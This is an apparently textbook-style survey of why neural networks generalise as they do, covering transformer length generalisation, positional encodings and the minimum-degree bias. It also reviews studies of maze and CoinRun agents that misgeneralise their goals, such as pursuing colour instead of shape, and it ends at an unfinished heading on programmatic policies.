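A transformer can copy a sequence that has no repeated tokens by using an induction head, an attention pattern that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. If the prompt is "a c d b" and the model has just written "c", it finds "c" in the prompt and writes "d". This fails for "a b a a", because "a" is followed by "b" in one place and by "a" in another. The model then has to compute its position in the copy and find the same position in the prompt, which requires arithmetic on positions.

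### Addition with index hints

Addition also requires arithmetic on positions, because the model has to find the two digits with the same place value. Zhou and colleagues therefore put a letter before each digit as an index hint. With hints, 54 + 37 becomes "a 5 b 4 + a 3 b 7", and the model can match digits by searching for the same letter.

They also reversed the answer, so that the model writes "b 1 a 9" instead of "a 9 b 1". The model can then use the digit it has just written to determine whether to carry. Here 4 + 7 = 11, so it writes 1 and adds the carried 1 to the next sum. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on carries through all the other digits, and the RASP-L program is much longer.

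With hints, both orders generalised to longer sums of random numbers. But such sums rarely contain long chains of carries. A carry passes through a pair of digits only if they add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so it passes through five pairs in a row one time in 100,000. A rule that looks only a few digits ahead therefore fits almost all the training data.

The researchers then tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chains (381 + 619 is a three-digit example). Most models that wrote the answer in reverse order were perfect once the training sums had more than 40 digits, but none that used the normal order generalised. When the training data included carry chains of every length equally often, models that used the normal order generalised to these sums too. This is good evidence for the third condition of the conjecture, because the rule and the architecture stayed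 the same.

A scratchpad, in which the model writes down intermediate results, can also shorten the program. For parity, the model wrote the running answer after each 1, and all runs trained on up to 40 tokens were then perfect at 50. Writing the sum of the digits modulo 10 first did not help models generalise, and a scratchpad for finding the most frequent token made the results worse. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) instead changes the architecture so that the model applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for problems that need more steps. It reports better length generalisation on copying, parity and addition.

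Finding the shortest program that fits a data set is usually impractical, so the conjecture cannot predict in advance how varied the data must be. It also does not predict how far a model will generalise. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a rule easy to learn. A large transformer with random weights mixes many computations together, and training may not find the useful one.

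### A theorem for idealised training

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length *n*, this learner takes all transformers that give the right output for every input of up to *n*/2 tokens and selects one whose complexity is within 1/*n* of the lowest among them. The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads (separate attention calculations within a layer), the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention that depends only on position. Without the last term, distant positions that never occur together in training could affect each other by accident in longer inputs.

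The theorem uses a Limit Transformer, a mathematical construct that has finite precision but accepts inputs of unlimited length. In the version relevant here, it can use position only through a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions, or through the distance between nearby tokens. If one such Limit Transformer expresses the rule at every length, the complexity of the learner's choices stays bounded, and once *n* exceeds some *N*₀, they are right on all inputs of up to *n* tokens. The converse also holds.

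The proof works because bounded complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms to consider. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some input length, so once the training inputs are long enough to expose at least one mistake by each, only correct algorithms remain.

Ordinary training differs from this in several ways. There are about 10¹⁵ binary sequences of 50 tokens, so no real data set contains them all. Gradient descent does not minimise this complexity measure, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights have a similar effect on the attention term. They also assume that the transformer uses the same algorithm wherever the input starts, and they give no practical estimate of *N*₀. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) partly addresses this with bounds that depend on both the number and the length of the training examples. More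 short examples may not be enough, since according to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), length generalisation often depends on neither the number of examples nor the size of the model.

To find out which rules meet the theorem's condition, Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP, a language whose programs count earlier tokens and compare the counts. For example, a program can decide whether a sequence contains more 1s than 0s by counting both. Every program in their extended version corresponds to a suitable Limit Transformer.

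They also proved that, in tasks the guarantee covers, the information that must pass from the first half of an input to the second grows at most with the logarithm of the input's length. The number of 1s among 1,000 tokens fits in 10 bits, but copying 1,000 random binary tokens takes 1,000 bits. Copying arbitrary sequences and adding numbers of any length therefore fall outside the guarantee.

Researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The tests included 17 regular languages, which are sets of sequences that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. The models generalised on all 13 languages for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists. One of those four looks trivial, since the model only has to decide whether the last symbol other than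 "e" is a "b". The researchers selected training settings that worked well on lengths up to 100, so models tuned only on the training lengths might generalise less well.

### How the encoding of position changes the outcome

Attention compares the contents of tokens, so transformers are usually given information about their order. An absolute encoding adds a different vector at each position. T5's relative encoding adds a learned number to each query-key score based on the distance between the tokens, with one shared number for all large distances. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the score that grows with distance. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so that their score depends on the distance between them.

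A causal transformer can also compute positions without a positional encoding. If one head attends equally to all tokens so far, and the first token has a value of 1 while the others have a value of 0, the head outputs 1/*i* at position *i*.

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared these five options in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, using transformers with about 107 million weights. They trained the models from scratch on ten tasks, mostly with lengths of up to 20, and tested them on lengths of up to 40. On most tasks, all five were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, the models without an encoding had the best average rank, with T5's encoding close behind. ALiBi came in the middle, and absolute and rotary encodings did poorly. Zhou and colleagues also found that models generalised worse to longer inputs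 with rotary encoding than with learned absolute encoding.

Other experiments show the same gap in performance between familiar and longer inputs. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), two positional encodings gave similar accuracy on a task with 40 tokens, but one was much less accurate when the length doubled. Removing the positional encoding improved generalisation on parity and on balanced brackets.

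Some rules need a positional encoding. One example is deciding whether a sequence made up only of "a"s has an even length. Huang and colleagues proved that C-RASP cannot express this rule without positional information. If each position is marked as odd or even, the model can read the answer from the last position's marker.

Inputs longer than those in training have position numbers the model has not seen. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) addresses this by giving short training sequences randomly chosen position numbers from a much larger range. The method generalised to longer inputs considerably better than earlier methods, in tests that included models trained on up to 40 tokens and evaluated on 41 to 500. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proposes a way to calculate whether one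 attention head can extend a position-based rule to longer inputs. Its predictions agreed with tests on tiny transformers, but they are only yes or no and do not cover rules that depend on content.

### Inputs that never vary in training

An input can also be unfamiliar without being longer. Suppose a network receives several inputs that are each 1 or −1, and the target is *x*₁·*x*₂. In the training data *x*₂ is always 1, so *x*₁ and *x*₁·*x*₂ are equal in every example, and the network learns to output *x*₁.

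| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Target *x*₁·*x*₂ | Network's output *x*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

When *x*₂ is −1, the output always has the wrong sign.

Any function of inputs that are each +1 or −1 can be written as a sum of products of the inputs, with each product multiplied by a coefficient. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, found that several kinds of network learn the minimum-degree function that fits the training data. Of all the functions that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, with ties decided by the next highest degree, and so on.

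They proved this for networks with many inputs in which only the last layer learns, so gradient descent from zero again selects the fit with the smallest L2 norm. With *d* inputs and suitable activation functions, a product of *k* inputs needs weights with a squared norm of roughly *d*^*k*, so low-degree functions need smaller norms. In the example, any function (1 − α)*x*₁ + α*x*₁*x*₂ fits the data, with a squared norm of about (1 − α)²*d* + α²*d*². Ignoring constant factors, this is smallest at α = 1/(*d* + 1), or about 6% for 15 inputs.

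Transformers with bidirectional attention behaved similarly in experiments with 15 inputs. One target treated all the inputs alike and its minimum-degree substitute did not, but the transformer still learned a function close to the substitute.

The same bias can prevent a network from learning parity. With inputs of ±1, the parity of two inputs is *x*₁·*x*₂. If the training data never contain more than one −1, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 fits them equally well and has a lower degree. At (−1, −1) it gives −3 instead of 1. Abbe and colleagues treat the number of −1s as a kind of length. They proved that if the target is the parity of 15 inputs and the training examples have at most six −1s, the minimum-degree function has a squared error of over 9 million. When they trained an ordinary multi-layer network and allowed fewer −1s, the low-degree terms grew and the full parity term shrank.

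### Where the predictions fail

According to *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024), a minimum-degree learner ignores every input that stays constant in training. If the later positions are constant in short training sequences, such a learner cannot extend any rule that uses those positions to longer sequences. Many transformers do extend such rules, so minimum degree cannot fully explain how transformers generalise to longer inputs.

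Zhou and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other. They trained a transformer to read 20 bits and output 1 only if all of them were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1. A minimum-degree function ignores those five bits, so it would score 50% on a test in which half the inputs had a 0 in the last five positions. The transformer scored 100%. The RASP-L program for this rule is a single line that searches all positions for a 0, and it would have to be longer to ignore the last five.

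Abbe and colleagues replied that this is a boundary case, because the rule uses every input. They trained transformers on the product of four inputs, with one of the four fixed at 1. When there were no other inputs, the transformer almost recovered the true rule. As they added irrelevant inputs, it soon switched to the minimum-degree function. Both accounts may therefore be right under different conditions.

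Causal attention can also weaken the minimum-degree bias. Abbe and colleagues trained causal transformers on the product of the first two of 16 inputs, with one of the two fixed at 1. The table gives the average share α of the true product over ten runs. The last column, calculated from the formula above, gives the output divided by the other input when the fixed input changes to −1. The correct value is −1.

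| Position encoding | Fixed input | α | Output ÷ other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| None | Second | −0.02 | 1.04 |
| Absolute | First | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Absolute | Second | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Only the first network outputs the correct sign, and its output is close to zero. The effect depends on where the inputs are in the sequence, and Abbe and colleagues have no general explanation for it.

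In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories, including C-RASP, with the behaviour of small transformers and frontier language models. No theory fitted all the results. C-RASP wrongly predicts that transformers will struggle with *k*-hop induction, in which a model repeats the induction-head search *k* times. The version of C-RASP they tested counts earlier tokens with equal weight, whereas transformer attention can select tokens by content. Limit Transformers can also select tokens by content, so the result does not contradict the theorem of Huang and colleagues.

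Predictions that a task is hard were correct much more often than predictions that it is easy, but the reasoning behind them was sometimes wrong. In the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers could not fit even the training data for parity. This suggests that gradient descent fails to find a solution, whether or not the architecture can express one. None of the seven theories explains why different tasks needed different position encodings.

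The frontier language models behaved differently from the small transformers trained on one task. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a theory of such models must include their data and training as well as their architecture. A short program is therefore weaker evidence about performance on longer inputs for a pretrained model than for a small transformer trained from scratch.

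## Maze agents that pursue an object by its colour or its shape

In the last section, a network trained on data in which *x*₂ never varied learned a rule that left *x*₂ out. A similar ambiguity arises when a maze agent learns to reach an object that always has the same colour and shape, because either feature is enough to find the object during training. Which feature the agent pursues becomes clear only when it must later choose between an object with the familiar colour and another with the familiar shape. Three groups of researchers have given reinforcement-learning agents this choice, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

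### A yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in randomly generated mazes adapted from Procgen, a collection of simple video games. The agent earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a different place in each maze so that the agent could not learn to go to a fixed position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. In 102 test runs, excluding those where the path to the gem led through the red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. If the designers wanted an agent that collects lines, this is goal misgeneralisation.

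In many of the original tests, the agent may have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line, so its choice doesn't necessarily show that it had learned the colour and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the images that the network received. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64. In a sample of 100 mazes, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. Objects that survived covered one to four pixels.

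To remove this problem, they built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, in which both shapes were visible and all colours were pure. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. In each experiment the agents differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Each test put every agent through 1,000 unseen mazes. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and a random agent about 96, so they could tell a change of preference from a loss of skill. An agent on its way to one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

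Most of the first 100 agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference and were just as quick. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A simple preference for colour over shape does not explain the change, since neither red nor green is yellow.

### How the network receives yellow

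The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so a yellow line on a black background appears in both the red and green channels. A network can find the line by using either channel.

A linear detector that ignores shape could give each object the score *w*ᵣ × red + *w*ᵍ × green, where red and green are each 0 or 1. If training requires a score of 1 for the yellow line, which is both red and green, then *w*ᵣ + *w*ᵍ = 1, the same equation as for the two weights in the heating example. A yellow gem also scores 1, a red line scores *w*ᵣ, and a green line scores *w*ᵍ. If one seed ends with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and another with 0.7 and 0.3, both agents find the yellow line equally well, but they rank the red and green lines in opposite orders.

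Ramanauskas and Şimşek found roughly this pattern when they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. The detector also implies that agents with a large *w*ᵍ should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line. Across the 100 agents, a straight-line relation with preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variation in preference for the yellow gem (R² = 0.56).

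The researchers had expected a closer relation, and shape probably accounts for some of the difference. If both weights are positive, a green line can't score higher than a yellow gem, which has the same green light plus red light. The agents that preferred the green line must have either given red light a negative weight (for example, −0.2 for red and 1.2 for green) or responded to shape. Agent 8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. No colour-only detector of this kind can produce that order, because both weights would have to exceed 1 while adding up to 1.

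The background also affected the choice. The colours in Procgen's background textures are spread unevenly over the three channels, which can make an object easier to see in one channel than another. With plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

Agents trained to reach a red line on black split about evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, and this result remains unexplained. The line they trained on appears in a single channel, so they should have had only one way to detect it. The linear detector suggests a possible reason for the split. Training on the red line sets *w*ᵣ to 1 and leaves *w*ᵍ at its random starting value. The yellow line then scores 1 + *w*ᵍ and the gem scores 1, so the starting value determines which scores higher. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the walls and the mouse that represents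 the agent also have colours, which can change *w*ᵍ during training.

A few agents behaved unlike any others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Agent 439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. Agent 2875 did worse than random movement when both lines had a single primary colour. The researchers estimate that about 1 in 500 agents is such an outlier. This estimate is rough, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Even so, tests of a handful of training runs would probably miss behaviour this rare.

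### Preferences between 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young asked whether an agent's choices could be predicted from the goals it had learned and the order in which it learned them. Their goal objects had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They trained one agent to reach each of the 12 combinations. They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all.

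The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent met every pair in 100 mazes. In training these agents had seen only one object at a time, so their rewards did not determine how they should choose between two objects.

Their choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses *A* over *B* with probability

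*P*(*A* over *B*) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of *A* − score of *B*))

This assumption rules out most patterns of choice. If an agent chooses *A* over *B* 73% of the time and *B* over *C* 73% of the time, both differences in score are about 1, so it should choose *A* over *C* 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the favourite in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, they were right for 89.73% of these pairs, averaged over the 108 agents and 190 more trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, called a distractor.

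Shape usually had more influence than colour. Of all the shapes and colours, the cross had the most influence and black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the least. But the balance between shape and colour depended on the object used in training. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds.

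Agents also kept their early goals when trained on new ones. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, training an agent on a red diamond and then a red cross mostly raised its preference for red in the second stage, and its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross.

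### Latent policy gradients

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young replaced the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulated how training would change those numbers. They call the method latent policy gradients. "Latent" refers to the ten numbers, which nobody observes directly.

A list φ of ten zeros and ones describes each object, with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross". The list *w* holds the ten latent numbers, and a matrix *S*, the saliency matrix, sets how strongly they affect each feature. The value of an object is

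*v* = φ · *Sw*

so it is the value of the object's colour plus the value of its shape. The probability that an agent reaches a lone object before time runs out is *p* = e^*v*/(1 + e^*v*). If there are two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second and neither are in the ratio e^*v*₁ : e^*v*₂ : 1.

The simulated training increases *p* for the goal object by gradient ascent on *w*. The objective also contains τ times the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when *p* is one half and so keeps *p* from approaching 1. With a single object in the maze, the slope is

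(1 − τ*v*) *p*(1 − *p*) *S*ᵀφ

Everything before *S*ᵀφ is an ordinary number, so every step moves *w* along the same line. *w* stops moving when *v* reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a final *v* of 1.43 and a success probability of about 81%.

Many settings of *w* give the goal a value of 1/τ. They form a flat surface in the ten-dimensional space of latents, and *S*ᵀφ is perpendicular to it. Training therefore moves *w* to the nearest point on the surface, which mathematicians call a projection:

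new *w* = old *w* + [(1/τ − old *v*)/|*S*ᵀφ|²] *S*ᵀφ

The braking policy reached the smallest-norm weights for the same geometric reason. A second training stage starts where the first ended and projects *w* onto the surface for the new goal. This changes the latents only as much as the new goal requires, so the agent keeps part of what it learned about the old one.

If *w* starts at zero, the formula also gives the share of the goal's value that passes to another object φ′:

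share = (φ′ · *SS*ᵀφ)/(φ · *SS*ᵀφ)

The matrix *SS*ᵀ is a table of similarities between features. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly each feature drives generalisation, and its off-diagonal entries measure how training on one feature affects another.

### A red cross and what the agent learns from it

Suppose every shape has a saliency of 2 and every colour a saliency of 1, and no feature affects any other. *S* is then diagonal, and *SS*ᵀ has diagonal entries of 4 for shapes and 1 for colours. After training on a red cross, the denominator is 1 + 4 = 5. A blue cross shares only the shape, so it has 4/5 = 0.8 of the goal's value. A red diamond shares only the colour, so its value is 1/5 = 0.2 of the goal's, and a blue diamond shares neither, so its value is 0.

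If the agent first learns to pursue a red diamond, then after the first stage red is worth 0.2 and the diamond shape 0.8, measured as shares of 1/τ. A red cross is already worth 0.2 because of its colour, so the second stage only has to add 0.8. Red gains 0.16 of this and the cross shape 0.64, the same ratio as before.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
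| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.36 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The table reproduces the main patterns in the experiments. The first goal's features keep their value, and a shared feature grows stronger, which leaves less for the new feature to gain. The order of the goals matters only if they share a feature, as Brown and Young observed. In the third row, a red diamond is now worth 0.36 + 0.80 = 1.16 and a red cross only 1, so the agent should, oddly, slightly prefer its old goal to the one it has just learned.

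Brown and Young note that their equations resemble the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning. That model accounts for blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after a bell learns little about a light that later accompanies the bell.

### How well ten numbers predict a network

The researchers estimated 57 hyperparameters shared by all 298 agents: the 55 free entries of *S*, the value of τ and a common starting value for the latents. An outer loop adjusted them until the simulated agents' choices matched the observed ones as closely as possible.

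The measure of error was the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction of the outcome probabilities.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | 0.368 |
| Only the latest goal counts | 0.204 |
| No feature affects another | 0.177 |
| Both stages happen at once | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Best possible if each agent has its own feature values | 0.125 |

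The last row gives the lowest error possible for any model that adds separate values for colour and shape. It comes from fitting 2,980 numbers directly to the agents' choices. The full model closes about 89% of the gap between the error from equal probabilities and this limit. The model's error on held-out training histories was 0.153, so it did not simply memorise the data. A version fitted only to one-stage agents predicted the two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, against 0.378 for equal probabilities. This is the more impressive result, because the one-stage agents contain no direct information about what a second stage does.

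The full model and the one that ignores order fit almost equally well. Order effects exist, but they explain little of the overall variation, and Brown and Young concede that the full model may not capture them properly. The good average fit is therefore weak evidence for the projection formula specifically.

All the agents used the same kind of convolutional network, training algorithm and maze, and each training history had only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar histories largely substitute for repeated seeds. That is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but less convincing for individual comparisons such as the red diamond followed by the red cross, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that preferences can vary a lot between seeds. The method also needs behavioural data to estimate *S*, so it can't yet predict from a network's architecture alone which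 features will be salient.

### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

How visible the shapes were explains part of the disagreement. A shape that covers one to four pixels can hardly guide an agent, whereas each object in Brown and Young's mazes had a 16-by-16-pixel square. But shapes were also visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, where most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

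How colour is encoded probably matters more. A yellow gem matches the yellow line in both the red and green channels, while a red line matches it in only one, so this test favours colour from the start. Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each use a different channel.

Their floor may also have made the agents more likely to generalise by shape. It can't have been black, because the walls were. Against a light floor, red and blue crosses both appear dark in the green channel, so a detector that uses that channel will respond to both in the same way. Neither study tested this, but it would explain how the same kind of network can generalise by colour in one set of pictures and by shape in another.

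Strength also varies among colours and among shapes. In the fitted *SS*ᵀ, the diagonal entries are 8.9 for the cross, about 6.1 for the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. If the latents start at zero, a blue cross gets 63% of the value learned for a red cross, and a red diamond gets 29%. A blue diamond and a red cross each get 42% of the value learned for a red diamond, so the researchers might have reported no difference between colour and shape if they had used only diamonds.

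Experiments on image classification give clearer evidence of a preference for colour. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the class equally well. They then tested the networks on objects whose features indicated different classes. If an object has the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, the network's answer shows which cue it uses.

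A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a transformer for images) all preferred colour by a wide margin, over ten random starts each. The fully connected network and the vision transformer scored near 100% when the researchers counted colour as the right answer, and about 33%, or chance with three classes, when they counted any other cue. The convolutional network also made some use of size, shape and orientation. On photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity were equally informative, the networks relied most on ethnicity. The researchers connect this to the preference for colour. The result also shows that a cue that is easy to learn may be one that a developer has good reason to exclude.

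Scimeca and colleagues then looked for an explanation in weight space. Networks trained on the ambiguous pictures almost never relied on shape, so the researchers produced networks that did by training on pictures in which only shape indicated the class. These networks also fit the ambiguous pictures. The loss rose more steeply around them than around networks that used colour, and weight settings that relied on colour were far more abundant. The researchers attribute this abundance to colour's short description, in line with the bias towards simple functions that Valle Pérez and colleagues found in random networks.

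The agreement among the three architectures seems too little to support their conclusion that the preference depends on the cues alone. Teney and colleagues altered a constant in a network's activation function and thereby changed which cue it followed, and in the maze experiments the background and the particular shapes made a difference. A more defensible conclusion is that colour tends to be easy for a network to use when the relevant colours are easy to separate in the input channels.

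### Whether "goal" is the right word

All these descriptions assume that an agent has a goal, or at least a stable value for each object. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on another agent from Langosco's group. In training, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it, sometimes to the top-right corner, and in a few mazes to neither.

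The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes containing a square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. They predicted which path the agent would take from three measures: the distance between the cheese and the corner, the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese. The predictions were right in 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Although the agent can't move through walls, it was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line in the picture, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps.

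They also found that 11 of the 128 internal grids about halfway through the network were active at the position of the cheese. Replacing these grids' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese lay elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer often sent the agent to a place with no cheese. This edit worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any such edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

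A rule such as "head for the top right, and turn towards cheese when it is near" fits the training mazes and comes closer to what this agent did than either "reach the cheese" or "reach the corner". It is also misleading to say that training selected one of two equally good goals, because reaching the top-right region doesn't earn the reward by itself.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar split within a single training run on CoinRun, a platform game. During training, the coin always lay against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The algorithm trained a policy and a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions beside the wall, with or without a coin. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy walked through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

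These findings do not invalidate Brown and Young's scores, which predict choices well. But each score is an average over 100 mazes, so it doesn't show any effect of distance. If two objects have equal scores, the agent might be indifferent between them, or it might always go to the nearer one.

### Changing the goal by changing the mazes

In the examples so far, the parameterisation determined whether the agent pursued colour or shape when the training mazes did not. Training on different mazes can also determine this. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation.

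In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analysed when such a small share is enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly at the true goal there. Suppose a share α of training levels is distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average return, it accepts this agent whenever α is no larger than ε.

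The loss after training can be much larger. If α and ε are both 0.01, 90% of the later levels are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy loses more than 0.5 in each, the agent falls short by more than 0.45. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and whether it happens depends on the inductive bias.

Minimax-regret training instead has an adversary choose the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is largest. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere, so any policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including those it meets after training. An agent that ignores the cheese exceeds this bound, because the adversary will select mazes with the cheese far from the corner.

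In experiments with three grid worlds, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralisation until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in two of the worlds, and about 1% in the third. Regret-based methods store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them more often. In the world where the cheese was usually in a corner, agents trained with any of these methods learned the true goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, when given the exact best possible return, succeeded in every world even at 0.001%, the smallest positive share tested. The network design and reward were the same throughout, so the choice of levels changed which goal the agents pursued.

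The distractors of Brown and Young work in a similar way. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the maze also contains an unrewarded red diamond. In their model with a diagonal *S*, each step raises the value of the cross shape and lowers that of the diamond shape. Both objects are red, so the value of red rises only in proportion to the probability that the agent reaches neither. As the agent gets better at reaching objects, the value of red rises more slowly, and the agent learns mostly from the difference in shape.

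The theory assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels and that the reward is correct there. Finding them was difficult in a world where an agent collects keys to open chests. The training levels had many chests and few keys, and the test levels had the reverse. The most advanced method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past results. The agent rarely got a high return on the distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated the agent's regret. If the original supply of levels contained no distinguishing ones, regret-based training could help only when its random edits could create them.

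## Programs and neural networks compared as policies

All the maze agents in the last section used neural networks. A policy can also be a short program, written in a small language that restricts what the policy can observe and do. Several papers have reported that these programmatic policies work better in new situations than neural networks do. More recent experiments suggest that much of the difference came from what the policies observed and the reward used in training.

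### Policies in a restricted language

In the language of *DiPRL* (2026), every policy is either a single action or an expression of the form "if *B*, then *A*, else *E*", where *A* is an action, *E* is another policy, and the condition *B* holds when a weighted sum of the state's features is positive. One program in this language is "if *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*m* > 0, then heat, else do nothing", which is the heating controller that fitted the caretaker's log. A short program can therefore be as underdetermined as a network. Even if each condition could test only one feature, "if cold" and "if morning" would be equally short, so a preference for short programs would not determine what the controller does on a warm morning.

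Other languages contain ready-made controllers. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called PROPEL and applied it to TORCS, a car-racing simulator. One of the programs it found controls the accelerator with a PID controller, which calculates the error between a sensor reading and a target, then adds three terms proportional to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. In this program, the reading is the engine speed, and the target is 0.45 when the car is within 0.011 of the track's centre line and 0.39 otherwise.

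The coefficient of the current error is 3.54. If the reading is 0.35, the error is 0.10 near the centre line and 0.04 elsewhere. With the other two terms at zero, the output is then 3.54 × 0.10 ≈ 0.35 near the centre line and 3.54 × 0.04 ≈ 0.14 elsewhere. Only two of the car's 29 sensors can affect the acceleration, whatever the track.

Gradient descent is of limited use for finding programs. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) explains that expressive languages are often full of discontinuities, so researchers have to search through combinations of the language's elements. PROPEL alternates between gradient descent and search. It adds a neural network's output to the current program's output and improves the network by policy gradient while keeping the program fixed. It then searches for a new program that imitates this combined policy. When the new program reaches states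 that are missing from the data, the combined policy provides actions for it to imitate. After several rounds, PROPEL discards the network and keeps the program.

Verma and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse these programs are, on average, than the best program in the language. The bound applies to the training environment, so the claim that programs generalise better is based on experiments.

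### Expressivity and discoverability

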